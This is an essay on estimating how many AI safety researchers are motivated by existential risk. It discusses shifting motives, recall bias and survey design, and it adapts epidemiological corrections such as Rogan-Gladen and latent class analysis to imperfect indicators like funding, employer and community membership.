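Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who helped develop deep learning, described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He writes that his focus was purely scientific for most of a career that began in 1986. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that people could lose control of superhuman AI, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

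When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew during the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed the letter calling for a pause.

His research changed too. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero*, from June 2025, presents his new nonprofit as the result of a scientific direction he took in 2023. LawZero is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without having goals of its own. One use would be to estimate how likely each of another AI system's actions is to cause harm and block the dangerous ones. Bengio also hopes to reduce algorithmic bias and deliberate misuse, so his motives are mixed, but he would clearly count under the contributing-motive rule.

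It is less clear when Bengio would first have been counted. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) announces $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours". In a forum discussion of the grant, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one participant remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and thought a conference had changed his mind.

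That is six years before the date Bengio gives. Both accounts could be right if he became interested in safety as a research problem around 2017 and began to fear a catastrophe in 2023. In that case, a count by funder would have classified the money correctly, because Open Philanthropy was motivated by existential risk, but it would have misclassified Bengio.

### Staying for other reasons

Jaime Sevilla co-founded Epoch AI, which he directs, to get evidence and clarity about AI and its risks. He later wrote that he had become more skeptical of the risks over the previous two years. He had watched how society reacted to AI and taken part in several risk evaluations, and AI was developing more gradually than he had expected ten years earlier. He worried more about a concentrated AI industry, and about how humans would hold on to wealth in the very long term, than about a violent AI takeover.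 He also wanted AI to advance fast enough for his parents, his friends and himself to benefit.

Sevilla wrote that understanding AI and its risks was still a large part of his motivation. A DeepMind employee who disagreed with him about the risks described him as sincerely motivated by reducing them, though not 100%. He therefore probably still counts under the contributing-motive rule. He may no longer count under the primary-motive rule, but he listed his reasons without saying which was strongest.

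Cases where a researcher loses the motive completely are harder to document. Someone who no longer fears extinction has little reason to say so, especially if her funder still fears it.

### Picking up the concern from colleagues

Someone who joins a safety team for the salary may come to share her colleagues' worries without noticing. Colleagues may have influenced even Bengio. A participant in the forum discussion of Bengio's grant wrote that David Krueger, then one of Bengio's students, ran AI safety meetups at the institute and played a significant role in getting him interested in the subject. Bengio doesn't mention this in his essay, though he includes Krueger in a long list of people he thanks.

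The evidence about groups is better. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who answered the effective altruism survey in both 2015 and 2017. Between the two surveys, 36 of them (about 20%) raised AI to a top or near-top cause, while 7 (about 4%) stopped rating it that highly. People who had discovered the movement by 2013 were also more favorable to AI as a cause than later arrivals. Hurford and Barnett concluded that exposure to the movement seems to make people more inclined to support AI safety.

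That explanation is plausible, but AI also advanced between 2015 and 2017, and some of the 36 might have changed their minds without meeting another effective altruist. The early arrivals may have liked the cause from the start. People who had drifted away from the movement were also less likely to answer twice. As with other surveys of the movement, a high rating for AI doesn't show why anyone does their job.

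### Leaving because of the concern

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He finally quit because AI models were becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win.

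Giving up the shares makes his statement more believable than a signature on an open letter, which requires much less sacrifice. But it doesn't show when he became worried. He may have had the same fears when he joined and changed his mind only about whether he should help build the systems.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wasn't doing safety research, so his resignation shouldn't change a count of safety researchers. A count of everyone who works for a company with a safety mission would have included him until his fear of extinction led him to leave.

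Mrinank Sharma worked on safety at Anthropic until February 2026. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he wrote that the danger came from several connected crises, not only from AI. Removing him from a count of safety staff is correct, but his departure doesn't mean he had stopped worrying. People can also leave a job and stay in the field, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

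Public resignations are a poor sample of departures. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million in two days for Sharma's. Someone who gradually loses interest in extinction risk and moves to a product team probably doesn't post about it.

### How quickly each indicator registers a change

Most indicators record something a person did in the past, so they can be years out of date.

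| Indicator | When someone gains the motive | When someone loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a new survey | At once | At once |
| Community membership | When she joins a forum or attends an event | Hardly ever, if old accounts and pledges still count |
| Funder | When she gets a grant from a concerned funder | Not until the grant ends, and never in a list of past grants |
| Organization's mission | When she changes employer | When she changes employer |
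| Research topic | When she changes projects and publishes the results | When she changes projects, which she may never do |

Indicators usually take longer to reflect the loss of the motive than its gain. A newly worried researcher has reasons to change her project or apply for a safety grant, whereas one who stops worrying can keep her project, grant and forum account. Outdated indicators will therefore tend to overstate how many existing researchers have the motive. They will also miss newly worried researchers like Bengio for a while. A survey in the summer of 2023 could have recorded his change immediately, but a count by organizational mission would have missed it until LawZero launched two years later.

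### Why people misremember their motives

A new survey could ask researchers why they first entered the field, but people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023), in *From Primary to Presidency*, surveyed 602 Americans about the presidential candidates in May 2016, and asked them again just before the election. In May, Democrats who didn't support Hillary Clinton rated her 42 out of 100 on average. Those who returned in the autumn rated her 51, and remembered their May rating as 47.

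Across four candidates, people's current ratings predicted their memories of their original ratings better than the original ratings themselves did (standardized coefficients of 0.58 and 0.37). Current ratings were more strongly linked to memories among people who were more confident in their memories. Even after reading an explanation of this bias, only 24% accepted that it might have affected them.

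But people remembered whom they had supported much better. About 90% of the Democrats correctly recalled whether Clinton had been their choice for the nomination. If people remember motives in a similar way, researchers should remember whether existential risk was a reason better than they remember how strong a reason it was. That would make the contributing-motive rule the safest one for questions about the past.

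However, many researchers would have to think back five or ten years rather than six months. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) describes a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1972 and 1976. About 22% had changed their party allegiance, and 91% of those people said they hadn't.

Lowenthal and Loewenstein also summarize the psychologist Michael Ross's explanation that people recall their past views by starting with what they think now and adjusting for how they think they have changed. Someone who sees herself as consistent will remember too little change, but someone who believes she has changed may remember too much.

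Bengio may have understated how much he once understood about the risk. In January 2026 he told Fortune that roughly three years earlier, he had "started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks". But in his 2023 essay, he wrote that he had understood the arguments in Russell's book intellectually when he read it. He may simply have used "understand" in a stronger sense in the interview. Still, someone who read only the interview would think he knew less about the danger in 2019 than he did.

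People's sense of identity can make them misremember their past views more. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Germans who had been vaccinated against COVID-19 overestimated how risky they had thought the disease was in 2020, while unvaccinated people underestimated it. The distortion was larger among people who considered their vaccination status an important part of their identity. Offering money for accurate answers reduced the distortion, so people hadn't simply forgotten. Similarly, a researcher whose friends all see themselves as trying to save the world might remember always having wanted to do so, even if that wasn't the case.

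The reasons people give for choosing a career can also depend on when they are asked. In *Money, money, money?*, Cassar (2007) followed people who were starting businesses. They rated financial success and self-realization as significantly less important reasons for starting if they were asked once the business was running.

Asking people whether their motives have changed doesn't help much. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* collected moral judgments from the same people on three occasions. Only about a sixth of the shifts in their ratings came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the questions. Old job applications and emails would be better evidence than memory of why someone entered the field, although applicants may have written what they thought the reader wanted.

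### A field that grows from 100 to 400

A hypothetical field shows how much these changes affect a total. In 2022 it has 100 researchers, 80 of them motivated by existential risk. By 2026, ten of those 80 have lost that motive and five of the other 20 have gained it. Nobody has left, and 300 people have joined, 90 of them with the motive. The example assumes that everyone in the field in 2022 still had the motive they entered with, and that no newcomer's motive has changed since joining.

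| Researchers | People | Counted by current motive | Counted by entry motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| There in 2022, kept the motive | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| There in 2022, lost it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| There in 2022, gained it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| There in 2022, never had it | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Joined with it | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Joined without it | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 165 | 170 |

Counting researchers by their entry motives instead of their current ones wrongly includes ten people and misses five, so the total is only five too high even though 15 people are misclassified. Those 15 errors would matter more to someone trying to predict which researchers will leave.

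Assuming that newcomers resemble earlier researchers causes a much larger error. In 2022, 80% of researchers had the motive. Applying that share to all 400 gives 320, nearly twice the true figure of 165. Of the 155 extra people, 150 come from expecting 240 newcomers to have the motive when only 90 do, and the other 5 come from changes among the original researchers. Counting people by their motive at entry would be wrong by at most 80, even if all 80 of the original researchers who had the motive in 2022 had lost it.

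In a fast-growing field, an old estimate of the share of researchers motivated by existential risk can easily be misapplied to the present. McAleese projected in the other direction, applying current staff numbers to earlier years. The proportion of conference papers on safety with a known tie to a safety organization or funder has fallen by about half, which suggests that newcomers differ from earlier researchers, although such a tie doesn't establish a researcher's motive.

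Individual changes won't always cancel out. In Hurford and Barnett's sample, about five people moved toward AI for every one who moved away, so assuming that everyone still held their 2015 views would have made the total much too low.

Memory errors could also hide the changes completely. Suppose that in 2026 the ten researchers who lost the motive have forgotten having it, and the five who gained it believe they always had it. A survey about entry motives would then find 165 people instead of 170, the same number as the count by current motive.

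### Asking the same people every year

A study that surveyed the same researchers every year, and added newcomers as they arrived, would not depend on people remembering their past motives. It could use the motives questionnaire described earlier and link each person's answers across years with a code instead of a name. It should keep surveying people who leave AI safety, because otherwise it couldn't show whether losing the motive makes people more likely to leave.

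Existing surveys can't separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of 1,944 effective altruists said they prioritized a different cause from when they got involved, but that figure depends on their memory of their earlier priorities. When climate change overtook AI risk in that year's results, Rethink Priorities couldn't tell whether members had changed their minds, newcomers had different priorities, or the survey had reached a different mix of people. Ballan reports that the priority given to AI risks rose steadily through 2024, but that trend has the same three possible explanations.

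People sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and Zaller and Feldman (1992) warn that two surveys aren't enough to distinguish this random fluctuation from a real change of attitude. Suppose none of the 400 researchers changes motive, but each has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box in each year's survey. After two surveys, about 38 will appear to have gained or lost the motive. In a third, about half of those 38 will return to their first answer, whereas nearly everyone who had really changed would keep the new one.

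In later years, the study could also ask people to recall their earlier answers. Comparing what they remember with what they originally answered would directly measure recall bias among safety researchers, and might let us roughly correct older surveys that relied on memory.

The biggest practical problem would be people dropping out. Only 329 of Grady and colleagues' 602 participants were still answering after about eight months. In the invented field, suppose 60% of the 70 people who kept the motive answer again, but only 30% of the ten who lost it do. The study would then have answers from 42 people who kept the motive and 3 who lost it, so the estimated share who lost it would be 7% instead of 12.5%. Paying participants would help, as would a very short form for people who no longer want to answer all the questions.

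Yearly answers would show whether newcomers already have the motive when they arrive or acquire it later. It would be harder to tell whether they get it from colleagues, because an alarming new AI model could worry everyone in the same year. The study could take people who gave the same answers at the start and compare those who join teams where most members fear extinction with those who join other teams. If the motive spreads through colleagues, a larger share of people on the worried teams should acquire it. This comparison could still mislead if people choose teams whose worries they are already beginning to share.

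## Correcting and combining the indicators

Until someone runs a study like that, people who count researchers have to use indicators that are often wrong. If they know how often an indicator is wrong, they can correct the total without knowing which people it misclassifies. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

Correcting an indicator's count requires two numbers, its sensitivity and its specificity. Sensitivity is the share of researchers motivated by existential risk whom the indicator flags. If it flags 60 of every 100, its sensitivity is 0.6. Specificity is the share of researchers without that motive whom it leaves out. If it flags 10 of every 100 of them, its specificity is 0.9.

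### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Some of the people an indicator flags have the motive and the rest don't, so the observed share is the sum of two parts:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

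true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they called the uncorrected share of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is.

Suppose an indicator with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 300 of 1,000 safety researchers. The true share is then 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, which means 400 people. As a check, the indicator would flag 60% of those 400, which is 240, and 10% of the other 600, which is 60, for a total of 300.

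The table keeps the sensitivity at 0.6 and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | Flagged, with the motive | Flagged, without it | Estimated number with the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 240 | 60 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The same 300 flagged people are consistent with every row, so examining the list of names won't help anyone choose between 500 and zero. The estimate also depends on sensitivity. With specificity held at 0.9, a sensitivity of 0.5 gives 500 people and one of 0.7 gives 333.

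Some assumed error rates are impossible. A specificity of 0.6 would give minus 500 researchers, because the indicator would have flagged at least 400 people even if nobody had the motive. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show that if the observed share is 30% and the specificity is above 0.7, the sensitivity must be at least 0.3. They advise anyone testing a range of error rates to drop the combinations that don't fit the data.

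The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the indicator then flags people with and without the motive at the same rate. When the sum is just above 1, the formula still works, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.7, ten extra flagged people would raise the estimate by 100.

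Sometimes the correction changes almost nothing. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier flagged 26.1% of add-on skills for AI agents as having security vulnerabilities. A check of 200 skills gave a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and the corrected share was 26.5%. The classifier made many mistakes, but the missed cases and false alarms nearly canceled out.

### Why specificity matters most when the motive is rare

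Uncertainty about an indicator's specificity affects the count most when few people have the motive, because the indicator can then flag many others by mistake. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at roughly 90,000. If 500 of them do their research because of existential risk, an indicator with a sensitivity of 60% would find 300 of them. With a specificity of 99%, it would also flag 895 people without the motive, and at 98% it would flag 1,790. A change of one percentage point in specificity therefore changes the count by 895 people, compared with five for the same change in sensitivity.

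A COVID-19 antibody study had this problem in April 2020. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of reported cases. In earlier trials, the test had given 2 false positives among 401 people known not to have the antibodies, so its specificity seemed to be about 99.5%. But 401 people are too few to rule out a specificity of 98.5%, at which false positives alone would account for all 50 positive results. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalyzed the raw results to account for this uncertainty and estimated that 0% to 1.8% had been infected.

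One way around the problem is to narrow the population first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studies how often police reports of car crashes involve pregnancy, which appears in about one report in a thousand. It applies the correction only to reports that a first search picked out, where pregnancy was far more common. Someone counting researchers could similarly start with people who work on AI safety instead of everyone in AI. The correction would then be much steadier, but it would not account for anyone the first search missed.

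### Interviewing a random sample

To find the error rates, a counter could draw 200 of the 1,000 researchers at random and interview them with the questionnaire about motives. Suppose 80 have the motive and the indicator flagged 48 of them. Its sensitivity is 48/80, or 0.6. If it also flagged 12 of the other 120, its specificity is 108/120, or 0.9.

The sample has to include people the indicator didn't flag. Interviewing only flagged researchers would show that 80% of them have the motive, but it would miss the 160 motivated researchers among the other 700. Interviewing only the staff of safety organizations has the same problem.

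Each of the three rules for mixed motives also needs its own error rates. If extinction risk is a minor reason an engineer works at a safety nonprofit, counting that engineer is correct under the contributing-motive rule but a false positive under the primary-motive rule.

Error rates estimated from a sample are uncertain, so the corrected total is too. By Edwards and colleagues' formula, the estimate of 400 would have a 95% range of about 280 to 520. Smaller samples can make the corrected figure too uncertain to be useful. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity from only 32 people without HIV.

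In the invented example, the counter would do better to skip the correction and estimate the share directly from a random sample, without any indicator. If 80 of 200 randomly chosen researchers have the motive, the estimated share is 40%, with a 95% range of about 33% to 47%, or 330 to 470 people. The correction gives a wider range of 280 to 520.

The indicator can still make the estimate from the interviews slightly more precise. Suppose 84 of the 200 people interviewed have the motive (42%), and the indicator had flagged 66 of them (33%), compared with 30% of the whole field. The sample happens to contain slightly too many people of the kind the indicator flags, so 42% is probably too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that would subtract a fraction of the 3-point gap between the sample and the field, choosing the fraction that makes the result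 most precise. Subtracting half the gap would give 40.5%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful for counts without interviews, such as next year's, because a counter can reuse the error rates. But this works only if those rates stay the same. Suppose another scandal makes researchers hide their links to effective altruism, and the sensitivity of community membership falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The indicator would flag 240 people instead of 300. With the old error rates, the correction would give 280 motivated researchers instead of 400. The counter would report a drop of 120, even though only the number who admitted to being members had changed.

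The Santa Clara researchers later collected 13 studies of their test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed the error rates to differ from study to study, the top of their range rose to 16%, because three studies were too few to show how much sensitivity varies. It fell to 2.1% only after they assumed that the rates don't vary much. AI safety has no comparable studies of error rates to draw on.

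### When the interviews are wrong too

The correction described so far relies on interview answers being true, but people can misreport or misunderstand their own motives. Suppose 400 researchers have the motive and 100 of them would hide it from an interviewer. Interviewing everyone would find 300. Correcting the indicator with error rates calculated from those answers would also give 300, because the correction can recover only the number of people who would report the motive.

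Medical researchers have the same trouble when they judge a new test by an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls the results "apparent" error rates. A popular rapid COVID-19 test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections in the study behind its emergency authorization. But that study used PCR tests to determine who was infected, and PCR tests also miss some infections. Obradović calculates that if PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%.

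The rapid test looked better than it was because the two tests can miss the same people. The same could easily happen with motives, since a researcher who hides her fear of extinction from an interviewer may also stay away from LessWrong. If 100 of 400 motivated researchers hide the motive and avoid the community, and 240 of the other 300 are members, membership will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.8 when its true sensitivity is 240 of 400, or 0.6.

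### Estimating errors from agreement

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement between tests, without knowing anyone's true status. The method is an example of latent class analysis, which assumes that people fall into hidden groups, here those motivated by existential risk and those who are not.

With three indicators, the method works like this.

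1. The counter sorts researchers by which indicators flag them. There are eight possible patterns, from all three to none.
2. She writes down how common each pattern should be, given the true share and the three indicators' sensitivities and specificities. For example, the share flagged by all three is the true share times the three sensitivities, plus the remaining share times the three false positive rates.
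3. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed patterns.

Eight patterns give seven independent numbers, since their shares must add up to 100%. There are also seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the true share), so the data are just enough to estimate them.

Two indicators are enough if they are applied to two populations in which different shares of people have the motive. Hui and Walter used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%. Other researchers had given the same tests to 362 patients with proven tuberculosis and found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

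This version requires each indicator to have the same error rates in both populations. Companies and universities, the obvious pair for AI safety, don't meet this requirement because an employer's stated mission identifies hardly any of the motivated researchers at universities.

Both versions also assume that the indicators' errors are independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that once someone knows whether an animal has the disease, the result of one test shouldn't change what they expect from another. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two skin tests don't fit that description very well, and Obradović mentions reactions to tuberculin as a case where tests may well err together.

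### One network, three indicators

The assumption is badly wrong for AI safety. Suppose a graduate makes friends through LessWrong, and one of them tells her about a job at an alignment nonprofit, funded by Coefficient Giving. Once she takes it, she has three flags, for community membership, employer and funder, but all three come from knowing these people. She would have the same flags if she had taken the job because she liked her friends. A professor who fears extinction but has never met any of them would have no flags.

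Such chains are likely in this field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The links aren't perfect, since members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations, according to an announcement of a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 researchers belong to this network. Of these members, 240 have the motive and 60 don't. Another 160 researchers outside the network have the motive. In the extreme case, all three indicators flag exactly the 300 members. Latent class analysis would then imply that 300 researchers have the motive and that all three indicators are perfect. In fact 400 have it, and each indicator has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9.

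The problem remains even if the indicators disagree a little. If each flags 90% of the network's members and 2% of other people, latent class analysis will still find a hidden group of 300 and estimate each indicator's sensitivity at 0.9 and specificity at 0.98. This happens because the method finds whatever hidden division best explains the agreement between indicators, which here is the division between people inside and outside the network. The estimates are correct for detecting network membership, but for detecting the motive, the true sensitivity is about 0.55 and the true specificity about 0.89.

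*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that ignoring a shared influence on two tests usually causes only a small bias, even if the influence is moderately strong. But the dependence is greatest when the influence is a yes-or-no trait that very strongly affects both tests, and belonging to a close professional network is nearly that kind of trait.

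Statistical checks might not reveal the problem either. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) reports on 504,000 simulated data sets with four tests, two of which tended to catch the same cases. Models that assumed independence typically overstated the sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points, and by as much as 40 in bad cases. They also tended to underestimate how common the disease was. A standard check for linked tests identified the right pair in 12% of data sets. In 65% it identified the two unlinked tests instead, because the model's estimates had shifted to fit the strongest agreement and no longer fit the rest.

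Someone who ran this check on membership, funder, survey answers and research topic might therefore conclude that survey answers and research topic were the suspicious pair.

It would be better to include the network in the model from the start. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) explains that models which allow for dependence normally need at least four tests, or outside information about the error rates. Five indicators are enough by that count, but if membership, funder and employer mostly measure one network, survey answers and research topics must provide most of the separate information about motives. Topics aren't fully separate from employer either, since *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* gathered many of its safety papers from a list of labs.

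### Requiring every indicator or accepting any one

A simpler approach is to count twice. The strict count includes only people whom every indicator flags, and the generous count includes anyone whom at least one indicator flags. The true number may still fall outside the range between the two counts.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2024) gives the formulas for combining tests with independent errors. If a person is counted only when every test flags them, the combined sensitivity is the product of the separate sensitivities. Three indicators with a sensitivity of 0.6 would catch only about 22% of motivated researchers, but they would almost never flag anyone else. If one flag is enough, the combined specificity is the product of the separate specificities. If the same three indicators each have a specificity of 0.9, their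 combined specificity falls to 0.73, while their combined sensitivity rises to 0.94.

The table applies this to the 1,000 researchers, 400 of whom have the motive. The last column shows the extreme case in which all three indicators flag the same 300 people.

| Who counts | Independent errors | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with at least one flag | 537 | 300 |
| Anyone with at least two flags | 276 | 300 |
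| Only people with all three flags | 87 | 300 |

With independent errors, the true number lies between the strict count of 87 and the generous count of 537, but that range is too wide to be much use. With one network, both counts are 300, and a reader would take their agreement for great precision. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the general pattern. When tests tend to catch the same cases, accepting any positive result finds fewer sick animals than formulas that assume independence predict. When tests tend to clear the same healthy animals, requiring every result to be positive removes fewer false alarms than predicted.

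The strict count is a lower limit if it wrongly includes no more people than the number of motivated people it leaves out. The generous count is an upper limit if it wrongly includes at least as many people as the number of motivated people it misses because they have no flags. Nobody can check either condition without knowing some people's real motives. The true number may therefore lie outside the range between the tracker's counts of 150 safety papers with a known tie and 954 safety papers.

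The strict count is still a sensible way to search a large population for a rare motive, since it removes most false positives if the errors are reasonably independent. It also saves work, because the counter only has to check the second indicator for people flagged by the first. In this example, that takes 1,300 checks instead of 2,000.

### The five indicators compared

A combination works best when its indicators go wrong for different reasons. The table lists the usual reasons for each.

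| Indicator | What it observes | Typical false positives | Typical false negatives | Mixed motives | Response to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers say | Answers to a question about their reasons | People who give the answer a funder or colleague would like | People who hide the motive or don't reply | Can apply all three rules, most reliably the contributing-motive rule | Immediate, if the survey is new |
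| Community membership | Labels, pledges, forum accounts and event registrations | Members who do the work for other reasons | People who reject the label or never joined | Counts a member fully, however weak the motive | Registers new members but seldom a loss of the motive |
| Funder | Grants from funders concerned about existential risk | Grantees who are curious or doubt the risk | People paid by governments, companies or ordinary university budgets | Can record the funder's main and lesser aims, but not the researcher's | Lags until a grant begins or ends |
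| Organization's mission | An employer's stated purpose and its staff | Staff who came for the pay or who work on products | Motivated researchers at universities and general technology companies | Treats all the staff it counts alike | Changes when someone moves jobs, or when the employer rewrites its mission |
| Research topic | The subject of papers, usually from titles and abstracts | People who study the same topic out of curiosity or for a company | People who work on ordinary topics or publish only on forums | Can't separate them, since any mix of motives can produce the same paper | Lags until new papers appear, and misses changes of motive within a topic |
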